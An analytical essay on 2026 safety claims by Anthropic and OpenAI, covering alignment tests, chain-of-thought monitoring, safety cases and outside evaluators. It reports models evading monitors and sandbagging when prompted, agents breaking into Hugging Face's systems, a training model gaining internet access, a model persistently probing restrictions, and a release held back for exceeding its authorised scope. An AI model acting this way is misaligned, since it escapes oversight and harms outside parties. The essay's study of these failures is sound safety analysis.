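The main safety claims for the September releases appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Claim | Kind of argument | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 cannot replace the rare expertise needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Inability | Tests, and comparison with an earlier model |
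| Opus 5.5 is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Inability | Tests and internal measurements |
| Opus 5.5's safeguards resist attempts at cyber misuse | Control | Tests, and comparison with earlier safeguards |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Trustworthiness and control | Tests, and experience with earlier models |
| Astra resists attempts to trick it into giving harmful help better than Sol does | Trustworthiness | Tests, some of them using tricks found in earlier testing |
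| Astra is better aligned than Sol | Trustworthiness | Tests |
| Monitoring adds protection if Astra misbehaves | Control | Tests, with mixed results |

None of these claims rests on a solid framework in Armstrong's sense. Some use direct transfer over a short distance. On weapons, for example, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic then gave Opus 5.5 the same biological safeguards as two other recent models. This is a fairly good use of direct transfer because Anthropic measured the similarity it depends on.

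To test alignment, OpenAI ran Astra on simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is an improvement, but Astra could still cause more harm overall. If Sol misbehaved on two tasks in 10,000 and Astra on one, and people gave Astra four times as many tasks, the number of incidents would double. A more capable model may also do more damage per incident.

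Anthropic claims that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low in absolute terms, and refers readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026). As part of the argument, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing. It gives four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training these models received, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

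Combining the grounds adds less if they could fail together, as the mushroom classifiers did. A model that hid its aims whenever it might be observed could undermine several grounds at once.

Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Sudden changes would undermine the use of earlier models as evidence, because they would break the approximate continuity that Shah and colleagues rely on.

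Experience has also made Anthropic less confident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Opus 5.5 then achieved the best score of any model on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests. It still kept its risk estimate at "low", which suggests that it does not consider a record score enough to lower it.

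### Monitoring a model that can evade it

OpenAI considers alignment its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional one. It monitors all external use in which Astra works with tools. One source of evidence is the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes while working on a task.

Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks this may largely limit the danger to tasks that need little reasoning.

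OpenAI replies that these results mostly come from tests in which people told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. This is reasonable as an estimate of how Astra will normally behave. But OpenAI uses the evidence for alignment to excuse a weakness in monitoring, which is supposed to help when that evidence is wrong. The two layers therefore give less protection than they would if each had to be adequate without the other.

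### How test results compare with use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a study of models that often "metagame", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will test or score them. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

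Models that scored better in the test still tended to behave better in use, so the test remained useful for comparing them. In a hypothetical example, model A ignores 20 per cent of warnings in tests and 8 per cent in use, while model B ignores 10 per cent in tests and 4 per cent in use. A developer would correctly choose B, but would overestimate its failure rate by a factor of 2.5. Overestimating is the safer error, but another test might lead developers to underestimate the rate.

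This supports claims such as "Astra is better aligned than Sol" more than claims about how much harm a model will do. A developer deciding whether a risk is acceptable needs both kinds.

To make tests more realistic, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. If the task involves tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in these responses can reveal the test, and more capable models are better at spotting them, so a test that seemed real to one generation may not seem real to the next. OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, including failures too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use.

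OpenAI, which has to make deployment decisions every few months, writes that evidence which established confidence in one generation of models "may no longer be sufficient for the next". This is the usual objection to direct transfer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their intended limits and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident showed a gap between expected and actual behaviour before release. Developers hope to study failures where they do little harm, but this test harmed an outside company.

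OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that developers should not rely only on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) suggests why a sandbox might stop being enough. It describes a different model, built to work on its own for long periods, that often kept looking for a way around restrictions where earlier models had simply stopped. A sandbox can thus have a good record partly because the models inside it gave up easily. A developer who expects the same record with a more persistent model is wrongly assuming that it will give up as easily.

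The incident doesn't show how often such failures happen, and outsiders know less about it than they could. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes the investigations as voluntary and too limited to answer some important questions. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

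OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses, and monitors all internal use that involves tools. Even with these measures, a model in training obtained limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI has also built a central control system that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command.

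### A release that testing stopped

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since named Astra as an example of a model it held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If the press account is right, the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, still did not do so reliably. Someone relying on direct transfer between the two versions could have released an unsafe model. OpenAI avoided this by testing the new model.

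The decision is good evidence that tests can influence a company even when it has already scheduled a release. It provides little information about how many problems the tests miss, because a developer learns about those only later, if at all. The model also displayed the failure during testing, and the release would have been harder to stop if the model had recognised the tests and behaved well in them.

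### Safety cases and outside evaluators

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

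The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They recommend that developers remove training tasks that reward cheating, contain and monitor models, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. Most of this is good engineering practice drawn from experience.

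One recommendation depends more on an explanation of how training works. OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's chain of thought, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. If a grader penalised incriminating reasoning, training could teach the model to leave it out while still misbehaving. A developer who follows this advice is using a small theory to prevent a failure, although the theory does not show that the model's written reasoning is honest.

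By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
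2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evaluators can check the second claim by experiment and the third from records. The fourth is a control claim, and OpenAI's own results on Astra make it harder to defend. The first comes closest to needing a theory, because evaluators must judge what a training process would have taught a model, including lessons that have not yet appeared in its behaviour.

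Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outsiders the same access as employees.

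### Finding and correcting errors

OpenAI defends its practice mainly by arguing that it can find and correct errors before they become too serious. When staff began using the long-running model, they saw failures that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

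OpenAI also found that models which improved on the new tests behaved more safely in real use. This is evidence that test results carry over to real use, at least for failures similar to those already seen. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should limit access to a model at first and be ready to withdraw it. On this view, they can proceed without a complete theory as long as they notice failures early and can still repair the damage.

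Some people who helped develop this approach now doubt it. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's system card and resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. Robinson wants AI companies to adopt safety practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but he calls alignment "a science problem" that more effort and resources alone will not solve. He wants new science before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

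Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regrets helping to popularise the phrase "iterative deployment". He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up sales and teaches nobody anything. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that the approach had been a massive success, and that if further scaling has now been shown to be too dangerous, people will have learnt even this from iterative deployment.

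Roon's reply works if the warning comes in time. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to change its methods, and it was not a catastrophe. But OpenAI learnt that its containment was inadequate because the containment failed, and developers who discover the limits of their methods this way have no assurance about how severe the next failure will be.

Traditional safety cases would not automatically fill this gap. Safety-critical industries have a history of using them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and listing its operating conditions, and argues that doing this for a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, acted well beyond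 the boundary their testers had in mind.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a debate safety case that would use a theorem as part of the justification for deployment, but several other parts of that justification are still missing. For now, developers rely on each new model being similar enough to the last for their tests to reveal what has changed. They have not stated a theory that would predict when this will stop being true.
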